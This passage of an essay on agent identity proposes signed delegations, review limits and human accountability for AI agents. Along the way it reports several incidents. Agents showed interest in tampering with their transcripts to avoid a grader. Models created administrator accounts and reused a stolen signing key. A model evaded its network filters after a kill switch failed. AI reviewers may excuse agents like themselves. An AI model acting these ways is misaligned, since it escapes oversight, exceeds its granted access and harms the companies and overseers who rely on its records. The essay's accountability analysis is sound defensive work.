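In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published much of the necessary vocabulary in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The document distinguishes between impersonation, where a program becomes indistinguishable from the user, and delegation, where the login token names both the user and the program. A later draft submitted to the IETF, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would have the user approve a particular agent by name.

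The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logins, also favors delegation over impersonation. Its *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that people who are constantly asked for permission will start approving requests without reading them. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST asked, among other things, how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization. This work mostly concerns what an agent may access, so a company would itself have to add the dataset's root and the session hash.

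Coding tools already leave simpler traces. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to each commit listing Claude as a co-author, unless the user turns this off. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. If a repository requires approvals, that person's approval does not count. The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use AI to add an "Assisted-by" line with the model's name and version.

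These labels help honest developers keep track of their work, but anyone can type a co-author line, just as TanStack's attacker typed "claude". Missing labels are probably more common than false ones, because a developer can paste an agent's code into a file and commit it without a label.

### An agent has no career to lose

The deterrence calculation depends on a penalty, and an agent has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose. Even the prospect of failing its task may not deter it. On the message board, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs because the results could help the others. One agent went ahead after being told that doing so meant "permadeath".

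The agents expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, but the expectation of being watched still affected the agents in a way an employer would not want. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, though their reasoning seldom mentioned deceiving humans. A developer can train later models to behave better, but this does not punish the agent that signed a particular change.

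An agent's signature is more useful for containment. As with a person's key, investigators can revoke the agent's key and list everything else it signed. They should then look beyond that agent, because thousands of others may run the same model and respond to a similar task in the same way. At OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. If every delegation included the model and task, investigators could search first for other agents given those unsolved tasks.

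Revoking one key may not be enough. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On July 19, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. The company therefore has to replace every credential the agent could have reached.

Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got around its network filters. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. A delegation that expires after 30 minutes ends without a kill switch, but it limits only what the agent does through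 systems that check delegations. It would not have stopped this model from contacting an outside website.

### Who answers for the agents

Schneier (2026), a security expert, thinks the law should apply to whoever deployed the agents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, he asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the internet in 1988. A court convicted Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, under the same law. On appeal, the judges held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. Morris released the worm himself, whereas nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters he saw no malicious intent.

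A signed delegation would not settle the legal question, but it would provide evidence of what the person asked the agent to do and which limits they set. For example, it could show that the person ordered the agent to poison a dataset, or that they gave it a vague task and access to everything, which may be evidence of carelessness.

Critics can fairly object that this makes the named person a scapegoat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and no engineer could have reviewed what they did. A company that requires a human name on every delegation will probably choose the most junior person involved. After an incident, it can blame that person for work nobody could have checked, while the managers who decided how many agents to run do not appear in the record. OpenAI's on-call staff in June would have been easy to blame this way, although the company had not prepared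 them for agents that organize themselves.

The best reply is to let people delegate only as much as they can review. Suppose Ana can check 36 changes a day, spending six hours at ten minutes each, and her agents produce 150. After a five-day week, 570 changes are waiting. The system could refuse to accept more from her agents whenever 36 are unreviewed, so that her signature still means she reviewed the change. This would slow her agents by about three-quarters, which a company that has paid for them will want to avoid.

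Reviewing a sample takes less work but, as with poisoned documents, easily misses rare problems. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had hacked a real company. A person reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. AI reviewers can read everything, but as Wijk and colleagues found, they make mistakes and may excuse an agent like themselves. A company could use AI reviewers to choose what Ana reads first, and require a person to read every change to shared training data.

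Someone also needs to be responsible for the limit. If Ana's manager wants all 150 changes a day to go through, the manager should sign an order overriding the limit, as with any other override, and the system can add the hash of that order to every delegation Ana issues under it.
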